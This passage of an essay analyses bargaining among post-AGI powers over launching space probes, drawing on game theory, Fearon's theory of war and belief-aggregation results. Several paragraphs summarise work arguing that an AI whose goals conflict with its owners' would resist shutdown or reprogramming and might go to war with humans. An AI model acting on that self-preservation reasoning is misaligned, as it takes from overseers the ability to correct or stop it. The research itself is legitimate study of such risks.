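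Some defenders of unilateral action would give the principle of conformity little weight. They point out that people already face strong pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, the fear of losing a job and, in some places, the threat of prison. They argue that in most fields society gains far more from people who defy the majority than it loses, and that another general rule against acting alone would mostly hold back progress. Where a technology is dangerous, they think people should argue about the specific harm.

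Bostrom and colleagues concede in their working paper that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, an implication they call embarrassing. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failures such as Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them. They also suggest that lone action may have done good because people were otherwise too deferential, in which case removing the curse without also removing the deference could make things worse. Or humanity may have been lucky, since its many gambles on new knowledge could amount to a single large bet that happened to succeed.

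Many of the heroic examples are not cases of the curse. Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape in the United States, disagreed with slaveholders over values, not over how well an action would serve a shared goal, so a vote among slaveholders would have been no evidence of whether she was right. Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in Vienna wash their hands in the 1840s, did disagree with his colleagues about the facts, so under the theory he had some reason to doubt himself. But he could try handwashing on one ward, count the deaths and stop if it failed.

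Whether a vote would have blocked Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War depends on who counts as a voter. Most officials with access to the documents presumably opposed releasing them, so a vote among those able to leak them would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote might have approved the leak. Officials whose conduct the papers exposed were also poor judges of whether the public should see them.

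A headcount can mislead even when everyone has the same aims. If 90% of a population gets its opinion on some question from one guru, that majority is about as reliable as the guru's judgment. If three of the five powers vote as the same AI adviser suggests, and the adviser is right 75% of the time, the vote is also right 75% of the time. People therefore need to form their own views for their votes to add information, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

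The slogan is good advice for a power that differs from the others only in its estimates. A power that thinks the voters are a cartel has a better excuse for defying them in action too. That excuse is stronger if the power publishes the cartel's secret plans than if it launches probes of its own, because publishing the plans lets the people they affect decide what to do about them. By launching probes, the power would make the decision for those people, just as the cartel would have done.

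## Bargaining over restraint

E would gain from a launch, so better evidence gives it no reason to wait, and a vote restrains it only if it obeys the result. The other four powers could make waiting better for E than launching. This requires agreement on the terms under which each power will hold back, but not on whether a launch is good.

In the earlier example, a launch is worth −2 to A, −1.5 to B, −1 to C, −0.5 to D and +0.5 to E. Suppose for now that the powers can pay each other in a currency worth as much to the recipient as to the payer (economists call this transferable utility). E would gain 0.5 from a launch and the others would lose 5 in total, so they can pay E any amount between 0.5 and 5 not to launch, and both sides will be better off than with a launch. If the four pay 2, for example, E is better off by 1.5 and the others by 3 in total.

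The four also have to agree on who compensates E for not launching. A would lose 2 from a launch, so it would be better off providing all the compensation itself than letting E launch, but B, C and D would then benefit without contributing. The same is true for B and C, so A, B and C each have a reason to wait for another power to compensate E, and E will launch if they wait too long.

### The disagreement point

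The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If nobody can stop E, E launches. If the others can stop E without losing anything themselves, E waits and they owe it nothing. E could then offer to buy their permission, but they would want at least 5 and E would pay at most 0.5.

| | E is free to launch | The others can stop E |
|---|---|---|
| E gets without a deal | +0.5 | 0 |
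| The other four get without a deal | −5 | 0 |
| Result of bargaining | All wait | All wait |
| Payment | Between 0.5 and 5, to E | None |

The outcome is the same in both columns, but the payoffs are distributed differently. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960, in Assadi's summary, that rational parties should always be able to find an efficient bargain if bargaining costs nothing. (A bargain is efficient if no other would make one party better off without making another worse off.) The same reasoning can favour a launch. If a launch were worth +6 to E, it would go ahead whether or not the others could stop it, but E would have to pay them at least 5 if they could and nothing if they couldn't.

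The result depends on what the powers can offer one another. If the four own nothing that E wants, E launches if it is free to and otherwise waits.

Which column applies depends on force and law, and many cases fall between the columns. Suppose an attempted launch would succeed only 40% of the time, because the others might destroy the probes first, and a failed attempt would leave nobody worse off. Without a deal, E then expects to gain 0.2 and the others expect to lose 2, so the price of restraint falls to between 0.2 and 2. A law against launching has the same effect as force if E would obey it or the others would enforce it.

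In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that bargains between rival value systems give more to whoever has more power. He suggests that the terms should roughly reflect each side's chance of winning if they fought for everything. This "might makes right" element conflicts with the common view that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way around it, since a party that could get more by fighting will refuse to settle for less.

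### Dividing the gain

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among the possible deals in 1950. Let d stand for what a party gets at the disagreement point and u for what it gets from a deal. Nash's bargaining solution is the deal that makes everyone better off and has the largest product of gains:

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)\cdots(u_n-d_n)$$

Choosing the deal with the largest product avoids comparing values between powers. Doubling all of E's numbers doubles the product for every deal, so the same deal still has the largest product. Nash proved that this is the only rule that is unaffected by such changes of scale, treats parties in identical positions alike, leaves no available gain unused, and selects the same deal when some of the rejected deals become unavailable.

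If E is free to launch, the five powers' payoffs total −4.5 without a deal and 0 if they all wait, so a deal creates 4.5. If payoffs are transferable, the product of the powers' gains is largest when they split this equally, which gives each power 0.9 more than it would get from a launch. E ends up with 1.4 and D with 0.4. D's result is odd because it receives a transfer from the others for agreeing to wait, which it wants to do anyway.

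D gets this payment because Nash's solution assumes that any one power can block the deal. But A, B and C could pay E without involving D. Tomasik notes that when there are more than two parties, a subgroup may do better by making its own arrangement. For transferable payoffs, he points to the Shapley value, which takes account of subgroups. A power's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total payoff when it joins the deal, averaged over all the orders in which the powers could join one at a time.

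| Power | Launch, with no deal | Nash's solution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1.1 | −1.025 |
| B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.775 |
| C | −1 | −0.1 | −0.525 |
| D | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.275 |
| E | +0.5 | +1.4 | +2.6 |

The others can achieve nothing without E, so the Shapley value gives E much more. Each of them pays E a little over half of what it would itself have lost from a launch. But D would do even better by refusing to contribute, since nobody can exclude it from the benefits of waiting.

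The main rival to Nash's solution comes from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, who proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two powers are dividing 100 star systems, and neither gets any without a deal. Every system a power can use is worth the same to it, but one power can use only 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives about 33 to the power that can use only 50 and 67 to the other, so each gets about two thirds of the most it could have hoped for.

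Neither solution reliably predicts what the parties would agree to. As Tomasik notes, any division that benefits both sides can be stable, because if one side insists on it, the other can only accept or ruin the deal. For bargaining among more than two parties without transferable utility, he lists three further proposals that can each give a different answer, and he is unsure which the parties would choose.

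### How payments can backfire

E can charge for its restraint only because it has probes. Under Nash's solution, E would gain by spending up to 1.4 to build them, even if it never meant to launch. The others would likewise gain by spending up to 1.4 on weapons that could stop E. This spending would only move the disagreement point, leaving the group poorer by the full amount. A payment to E would also show other powers that they could profit from being able to launch.

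E also has an incentive to exaggerate how much it wants a launch. If it convinced the others that its gain was 3, a deal would appear to create only 2, and an equal split would give each power 0.4. E would then receive 3.4 instead of 1.4. The powers that pay have an incentive to play down their losses. If E claimed a gain of 3.5 and the others admitted to losses of only 3, they would conclude that no deal was possible.

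A power that doesn't want a launch could still threaten one. D would lose 0.5 from a launch, but if it could bind itself to launch unless A paid it 1, A would be better off paying, since A would lose 2 from a launch. D's demand is extortion, because D wouldn't launch if nobody could pay it. E would launch even then, so it is asking for compensation for holding back. Outsiders may find it hard to tell them apart, since both have probes and both claim to want a launch.

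Forethought thinks threats could undo much of the good that trade might do. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never been involved. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to people who make them.

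Threats that someone carries out could do enormous damage even if they are rare. Suppose a power considers a star system full of suffering twenty times as bad as a happy one is good. If rivals carried out threats by filling 5 of every 100 systems with suffering, and the other 95 were happy, the total by that power's values would be 95 − 100 = −5. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means sacrificing something else of value. But it is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, and says it has not studied the question closely. There is little public writing on threats, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of them could make them more common.

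A firm policy of never giving in to extortionists would remove their reason to make threats. But refusing to compensate anyone for restraint would lose E's restraint as well as D's, while compensating any power that has probes would encourage more demands.

### What the powers can trade

Powers about to own star systems may not want money, but they can offer each other much else. Tomasik imagines a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning. If complete victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

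The welfarists could instead agree to keep some of every species and remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If both sides value this outcome at 60, where victory is worth 100, each gets 60 for certain. Both gain because each gives up what it minds losing least.

**Shares of space.** A wants an untouched galaxy and E wants one full of happy minds. Suppose A values every untouched system equally, while E's satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of systems it settles. If E settles 36% of the galaxy and leaves the rest untouched, E gets 60% of its maximum satisfaction and A gets 64%. An evenly matched war for the whole galaxy would give each of them 50% on average, even if the war did no damage. Both gain from the split even though only E has diminishing returns. Tomasik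 compares this to insurance, which benefits both sides because the customer dislikes risk and the insurer hardly minds it.

Forethought gives a larger example, in which most people want a fairly conventional utopia and a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups can also trade when they want different kinds of star system, need resources at different times or accept different levels of risk.

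The powers could also bargain over how to carry out a launch. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Critics want to ban the method, and the two sides agree that the company may use it only when an ethics committee finds a clear need. A might similarly accept a launch if the probes could make only a fixed number of copies and had to stay away from any system with life. Or E might wait in return for concessions on Earth, such as territory or more votes in an international body.

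One use of resources can sometimes satisfy two sets of values. Forethought suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members have both.

Powers with similar values can gain less from a deal than powers with different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Either of them would gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Two powers that both want to fill the galaxy with happy minds, but disagree about which kind, might therefore have less to offer each other than A and E do. The gains are likely to be especially small if both value each additional star system at least as much as the last.

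Tomasik thinks space would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. The powers could assign each other separate regions, or they could all send identical probes whose instructions follow an agreed compromise, so that no power could claim more than its share. Renegotiating later would be very slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre. But an early settlement would last only if the probes and their descendants followed their instructions for billions of years, which Tomasik considers hard to guarantee.

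Forethought argues that timing also matters because many people would get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources, so a bargain struck today could satisfy them. Once they are very rich, their main unmet desire may be for ever more. On the other hand, a party that expects its power to grow has a reason to delay. Tomasik thinks the small movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a lot, so he would not settle early for minor concessions. He compares this to Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

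### Why bargains fail

If rivals can make deals like these, it is puzzling that they ever fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states go to war when they know it will be costly. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each state more than $30.

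Suppose A and E might fight over the galaxy, whose value to each of them is 1. A would win with probability p, and a war would cost each side 0.1. A expects p − 0.1 from fighting. E expects 1 − p − 0.1, so it will let A have any share up to p + 0.1. If they agree on p, both prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

$$p - 0.1 < x < p + 0.1$$

Now suppose they disagree about who would win. A puts its chance of victory at 0.7, so it demands a share of at least 0.6. E puts A's chance at 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.5, and no deal is possible. If they compared their evidence and agreed that A's chance was 0.55, both would prefer any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 to a war.

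A deal is possible only if A's estimate exceeds E's by less than the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2, so no deal is possible. Agreement on the facts therefore still matters between powers with opposed values, because it could let A and E divide the galaxy peacefully even if they still want different things for it.

Like Harsanyi, Fearon holds that rational parties with the same information would agree, so he asks what stops states from sharing it. Part of his answer is that states have **private information and reasons to misrepresent it**. Each state knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and may get a better deal by bluffing.

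The launch shows how this can defeat a bargain that everyone would prefer. Suppose the other four would lose 5 but know only that E's gain is somewhere between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. Asking E is useless, because it would claim 4 whatever the truth was. If the four make a single offer of x, E accepts when its gain is below x, so their expected cost is

$$x \times \frac{x}{4} + 5\left(1-\frac{x}{4}\right)$$

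The four's expected loss is lowest when they offer 2.5. E's gain from launching is larger than that 37.5% of the time, and E then refuses the offer and launches. The four could always prevent a launch by offering 4, but on average they would lose more than if they offered 2.5 and risked a launch.

The same difficulty may explain why some obvious bargains never happen. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion could redirect the part of their spending that cancels out to a cause they both support. Tomasik has not heard of any organisation that does this. He suggests that each side may overrate how much its own money achieves, and that the less effective side would not want to accept worse than a one-for-one exchange because doing so would admit that its money achieves less.

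Fearon's other main cause of war is the inability to commit to a deal. E could take the payment and launch anyway. The others could pay in yearly instalments that stop if E launches, but the remaining instalments would always have to be worth more to E than a launch, so they would have to continue for as long as waiting mattered. If E dismantled its probes instead, the others could stop paying.

Dividing territory creates a similar problem. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them would win a war 60% of the time. They could divide the disputed resources 60/40, but the stronger country might use its share to become stronger still and then demand more.

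When the balance of power is about to shift, the rising side can be unable to promise enough to prevent a war. Suppose A and E divide resources worth 1 in each of two years, a war in the first year would settle both divisions, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A would win now with probability 0.7, so it expects 1.4 minus 0.1, or 1.3, from war. By next year, improvements in E's AI will have reduced A's chance to 0.1, and E would then concede at most 0.2. Even if E gave A everything this year, A would get only 1.2 in total, less than it expects from fighting now. E would like to promise A more next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. If A's chance were going to fall only to 0.5, E would concede up to 0.6 next year, and they could easily make a deal.

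The LessWrong post *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* argues that both of Fearon's main causes, especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI. In the example, A may attack even though E has done nothing hostile, because A expects to be weak soon.

Fearon finds **indivisible goods** less convincing as a cause of war. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, and a dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided destructive wars. If A and E could not divide a star system, a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war would give them the same odds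 without the damage.

The loser of the lottery would still have to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Fearon adds that domestic politics often rules out solutions that are possible in principle. The two candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns, but this would have broken too many conventions to work, and nobody seems to have proposed it.

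### Whether AI would make bargaining easier

Better negotiators might prevent some bargaining failures. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had known they were starting a total war. AI assistants could help leaders foresee such consequences, handle complicated negotiations and keep their tempers. If someone invents reliable lie detectors, leaders could use them to prove how determined they are.

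AI might also help powers keep their promises. Within a country, people can trust contracts because courts enforce them, but rival powers have no enforcer they all trust with enough force to control them. Assadi considers "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement without further orders. They could guard all five powers' probes and destroy any that a power tried to launch. Forethought thinks that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, and that AI delegates could find many deals that people would miss.

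Simpler methods might also help. Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. E could similarly deposit something it valued more than a launch, though someone all five trusted would have to hold it. E would also have to still want the deposit back after claiming a galaxy.

Some futurists expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code and changing it so that they cannot break their word. Assadi is not yet convinced by the evidence for this, partly because he doubts that AIs will necessarily be able to read their own code. Rivals building a treaty bot together could also try to sabotage it, as in the disarmament programming contest.

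Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and reaches a gloomier conclusion. Each side might badly misjudge who would win, because test scores reveal little about how an AI would fight and humans and AIs have never fought a war before. The two sides may also reason differently from the same evidence. Some people may assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so see no need to bargain with them.

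Goldstein also expects sudden shifts in power, because AI systems keep improving and sometimes gain new abilities abruptly. He cites Fearon's argument that rivals can often handle a gradual shift by bargaining, which makes abrupt shifts more dangerous. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would themselves change the balance of power. Letting an AI improve itself would make it stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make it weaker. Neither side can easily compromise on such questions, because its bargaining power afterwards depends on the outcome.

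If a war began, the two sides might want to limit it but have no obvious place to stop. People at war have often respected coastlines, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side had something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own.

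Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law, people and AGIs with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. An AI company owns its systems and would want to shut down or reprogram one with the wrong goals, so the system would have a strong reason to resist. Threatening to punish the system would do little to deter it, since it would already expect to be shut down.

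A grand peace treaty would not solve this problem, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to enforce the treaty in court. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people could credibly promise never to shut AIs down as AIs became more capable. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can make many small trades. People might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more makes peace valuable to both sides.

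The same reasoning could apply to the five powers, depending on how long they expect to need each other. Suppose trade is worth 0.1 a year to E and would end after a launch, which would gain E 0.5. If E expects to need the others for twenty more years, the remaining trade is worth 2 (ignoring the discount for delay), so E holds off. If it expects to be self-sufficient in four years, the remaining trade is worth only 0.4, so it launches. Salib and Goldstein think that human labour may remain worth buying for longer than many people expect, because people could specialise in whatever they do least badly compared with AIs. But a power that could make everything it needed from the resources of a galaxy might have little use for its old trading partners.

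Not all of Goldstein's worries apply to bargains between human-led powers, which have cities, borders and a long history of dealing with each other. These powers would still have trouble judging how strong a rival's AI was, and that strength could change suddenly. This could give them more reason to attack before signing a treaty, even though AI could also make treaties easier to enforce. Much depends on whether trusted enforcement is in place before the first large shift in power.

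### Values that refuse trade

Some people will not put a price on what they care about most. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a concession on a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise. This happens in disputes over abortion and holy lands, and even over Iran's nuclear programme. People seem more willing to give ground on one sacred value in return for a concession on another. If A considers the untouched galaxy sacred, a larger payment from E might only offend A. E might get further by giving up something E holds sacred.

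A might also think that settling a single star system would be as bad as settling all of them. No division of the galaxy would then satisfy it, but a deal could still reduce the risk. If A and E are evenly matched, a war gives E a 50% chance of settling the galaxy. A should prefer a lottery that gives E a 45% chance, and E might accept the lottery to avoid the destruction of a war. A might refuse even this because it believes agreeing to any chance of a launch would make it an accomplice. If so, A will insist on a complete ban, and the outcome will depend on whether it can enforce one.

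Some agents may prefer a gamble to any compromise. Tomasik imagines one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. They could still agree to hold a lottery instead of fighting a war.

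Spite leaves less room for agreement. If A and E each value the other's loss as much as an equal gain of their own, a war in which each loses 0.1 leaves neither worse off on balance, because each enjoys the other's loss. Any deal that was better than war for A would then be worse than war for E.

A power may also call a value sacred to get better terms. If A would accept 60% of the galaxy, it can hold out for more by claiming that it will accept nothing less than all of it. E could test the claim by making an offer, but a refusal would not show whether A was bluffing. If A was sincere, the offer might also make it less willing to compromise.

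## Agreements between powers that differ in beliefs as well as values

Bargaining is easiest when the powers agree on the facts and differ only in what they want. Most real powers will differ in both. This can prevent deals that would help everyone, as when two rivals each expect to win a war. It can also lead them all to agree to a step even though there is no single view of the facts on which it would benefit them all.

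### Spurious unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. Each counts winning as +1, calling off the duel as 0 and losing, which is fatal, as −5. If each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, each expects

$$0.85 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 5 = +0.10$$

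from the duel, so both want to fight. Suppose instead that they agreed on the first man's chance of winning, p. He would then expect 6p − 5 and his opponent 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is, so at least one of them would back down. If p were anywhere between 17% and 83%, both would.

The two men want opposite results and hold opposite beliefs, and the differences cancel out, so both agree to the duel. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to favour what the parties have agreed on, even if each of them is perfectly rational and can defend his own choice. A mediator therefore has to know why the parties consent. Gilboa and colleagues deny that society can justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they say they are not arguing against the duel itself.

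Two post-AGI powers could agree to an open race for the galaxy in the same way, because each is convinced that its own probes are faster. Requiring everyone's consent would not prevent the race, because everyone would consent.

An agreement to wait can also be spurious. Suppose A and E both sign a twenty-year ban on launches because each is 85% sure that its own AI will be far ahead when the ban ends. Once both powers can see who is ahead, the one falling behind will want to launch while it still can, which will strain the ban. A ban is more likely to last if A signs to protect the galaxy and E signs to gain time for reflection, because neither reason depends on the other power being wrong.

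Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this difference into a test. All the parties must want the deal, and there must be a single set of beliefs that would justify it for each of them. Trade based on different tastes passes easily, because tastes cannot be mistaken. The duel fails because no single set of beliefs would justify it for both sides. The test is lenient, since nobody has to hold the shared beliefs and they need not be plausible, but applying it doesn't require judging which party is right.

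### Combining beliefs and values separately

Suppose several powers set up a joint body, or a jointly owned AI, to decide for all of them. An obvious way to give it probabilities and values is to average the members' probabilities and, separately, their values. In the duel, the average belief is that each man has a 50% chance of winning. Whoever wins, the average value is −2, because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5. The joint body would therefore forbid a duel that both of its members want.

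Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that cleverer averaging cannot remove the conflict. They assume that the group maximises expected utility, as each member does, and that its procedure meets four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
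- If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
- The group never chooses an option if every member would prefer another.

They conclude that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs can satisfy all four, so one member's probabilities become the group's, whatever the others think.

Mongin proved a related result in 1995 without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) restates the result as showing that a group that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must have a dictator if its members' beliefs differ.

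A group can respect every unanimous choice by adding up the gain each member expects under their own beliefs. For the duel, this gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the group approves. But this counts each man as the probable winner. Nobody who cared equally about both men and held one consistent view of their chances could recommend the duel.

Most proposed repairs weaken the fourth condition. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow its members only when they all give the same probability to every outcome of the options in question. They prove that a group meets this requirement exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem by itself does not rule out zero or negative weights. On this view, the averaging procedure correctly ruled out the duel.

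*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes an objection called "complementary ignorance", in which members agree on a probability only because each lacks a different piece of information. In an earlier example, the probes escape only if two components are different versions, and each of two powers has inspected a different component. Both put the risk at 50%, so both may prefer to wait. The weakened condition would then require the group to wait, even if both components were version 1 and anyone who had seen both reports would know the probes were safe.

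Other work allows members to be unsure of their own probabilities. Nakamura considers people who find many probabilities possible but some more plausible than others. If each member cares about something that the others are indifferent to, a group that respects unanimity must still ignore somebody's values, unless all the members find the same probability most plausible. Two powers whose best estimates were 20% and 21% would therefore still have the problem. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the result depends on requiring the group to honour bets that rest on that one-point difference, and a group can decline to do so.

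Spurious unanimity can arise even when people's beliefs are identical, if those beliefs are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example of a reform with two possible outcomes. In one state of the world, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70. In the other, Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is better, because the reform's expected value is +10 for Ann at 80% and +10 for Bob at 20%. Yet the reform leaves them with a combined loss of 40 in either state.

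A mediator who noticed that neither of two powers would call waiting better could make the same mistake by concluding that the case for waiting was weak. Kurata and Nakamura propose that a group should follow its members' shared doubts only where the members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. The group must then take all of its members' doubts into account. If one plausible probability is taken from each member, the group must treat some weighted average of them as plausible too.

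### Settling the facts before the values

The powers could try to deal with the two kinds of disagreement in turn. A joint scientific body would first estimate what a launch would do, and the powers would then bargain over what to do about it. This is attractive because the remedies for the unilateralist's curse work best on questions of fact. If the powers adopted the joint estimate as their own, spurious agreements would also disappear. For example, two duellists would call off their duel if both accepted that their chances were even.

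If the powers keep their own beliefs, Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem applies, and the procedure will sometimes forbid what they all want. That may be good for the world, but powers that can each act alone are unlikely to obey a body whose decision they all oppose.

The larger problem is that the powers can fight over values while they are supposed to be settling facts. Suppose A and E will divide the galaxy according to A's estimated chance of winning a war, so an estimate of 55% gives A 55% of the galaxy. If the estimate is the average of the two powers' reports, A will report 100% and E will report 0%. The average will be 50% whatever either of them believes, so it will provide no information about A's chance of winning.

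Powers that appoint independent experts will argue instead over which experts to choose and how to word their question. If the experts have to estimate the chance that the probes "escape control", A will want the term to cover a probe that settles one system too many, and E will want it to cover only a probe that ignores a shutdown order. Both definitions are reasonable, but A's gives a higher estimate, which strengthens the case for waiting.

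The economist Robin Hanson's proposal to "vote on values, but bet on beliefs" is a well-known version of the two-stage idea. Elected representatives would define a measure of how well the country was doing, and betting markets would estimate whether a proposed policy would raise it. People who bet on what they wanted to be true would lose money to people who bet on what was likely. This is an advantage over a committee, whose members may face no penalty for a misleading report.

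For launches, however, the loss might be too small to deter manipulation. Suppose the powers have agreed to launch if the market puts the risk of an escape below 20%, and the evidence supports 30%. E can sell contracts that pay $1 after an escape for 19 cents each and expect to lose 11 cents on each one. Selling ten billion of them would cost it about $1.1 billion on average, which is little to pay for a galaxy. Other traders would profit on average by buying the contracts, and with enough money they could push the price back up. But money may be worth little after an escape, which would make the contracts less attractive to buy and E's manipulation cheaper.

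The powers would also have to vote on what to measure. A would want to count untouched star systems and E would want to count happy minds, so they would face all the difficulties of voting between rivals.

The two-stage remedy is therefore most useful for facts that rivals can check for themselves, such as the results of joint tests. It is least useful for questions like who would win a war, because nobody can test the answer safely and every power wants a particular one.

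### Bets that rest on different beliefs

If the powers cannot settle a factual dispute, they can make a contingent deal, whose terms depend on the answer. A might agree to let E launch after ten years if no test probe has escaped by then, and E might agree to give up its probes if one has. If A is confident that a probe will escape and E is confident that none will, both will like the terms.

Powers should be suspicious when a difference in beliefs makes a bet look good to both sides. Suppose A and E start with even odds that the probes will work, and each then runs a private test that is right 75% of the time. A's result is favourable and E's is unfavourable. A is then 75% confident that the probes will work and E is 25% confident, so both seem to gain from betting one star system at even odds. But when E accepts the bet, A can infer that E's result was unfavourable. The two results cancel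 out, and A's confidence returns to 50%. E can reason the same way from A's offer. Neither now expects to gain, and if they dislike risk at all, they will call off the bet.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that this holds generally. Their no-trade theorem assumes that the parties are rational, have a common prior, and have already made every trade they would want for other reasons, and that their willingness to make the new trade is common knowledge. Under these conditions, private information cannot give them a reason to trade.

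The duel shows why. If the men had a common prior and it was common knowledge that both expected to gain, each man's average gain over the states consistent with what they publicly knew would have to be positive. That is impossible, because their gains add to −4 in every state. Real powers may still want to bet, because they may have different priors or overrate their own judgment. But a power that finds a rival eager to take the other side should ask what the rival knows.

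### Deals that rest on shared uncertainty

Other contingent deals can benefit both sides even if they agree on every probability. Insurance is a familiar example, but a homeowner has to buy it before a fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some very large deals may likewise be possible only before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI, because afterwards everyone may know who came out ahead.

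In the main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining total dominance. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as getting 100 units for certain. An equal split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times more than those 100.

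The deal creates less value as the odds become more lopsided. The table gives the smallest guaranteed amount that each side would accept instead of the gamble, and the share of the 10,000 units left over for them to bargain about:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
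| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Waiting for more information therefore tends to reduce the amount left over. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will move them to 90% in favour of one side, though neither knows which. The amount left over will drop from 98% to 60% either way. Forethought proves that it falls on average from any starting odds, provided both sides update correctly on the same evidence. A side that is already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share for signing now and still do better than by waiting.

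The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources. If it rose with the square root instead, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and the equal split would be worth only about twice as much. If each side valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and the equal split would be slightly worse. Two powers that each want as many star systems as possible would therefore gain nothing from the deal except avoiding the losses from a conflict.

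Where the logarithm does apply, the powers can agree to an equal split even if they disagree considerably about the odds. If each is 85% sure that it will win, each values the gamble at about 2,500 units and still prefers the split. The split fails once either side is more than about 92% sure. By contrast, two powers that valued every unit equally and were each 85% sure would both demand about 8,500 of the 10,000 units. Risk aversion can therefore let overconfident powers agree without settling which of them is wrong. The agreement is not spurious, because both would also sign if they accepted that the odds were even.

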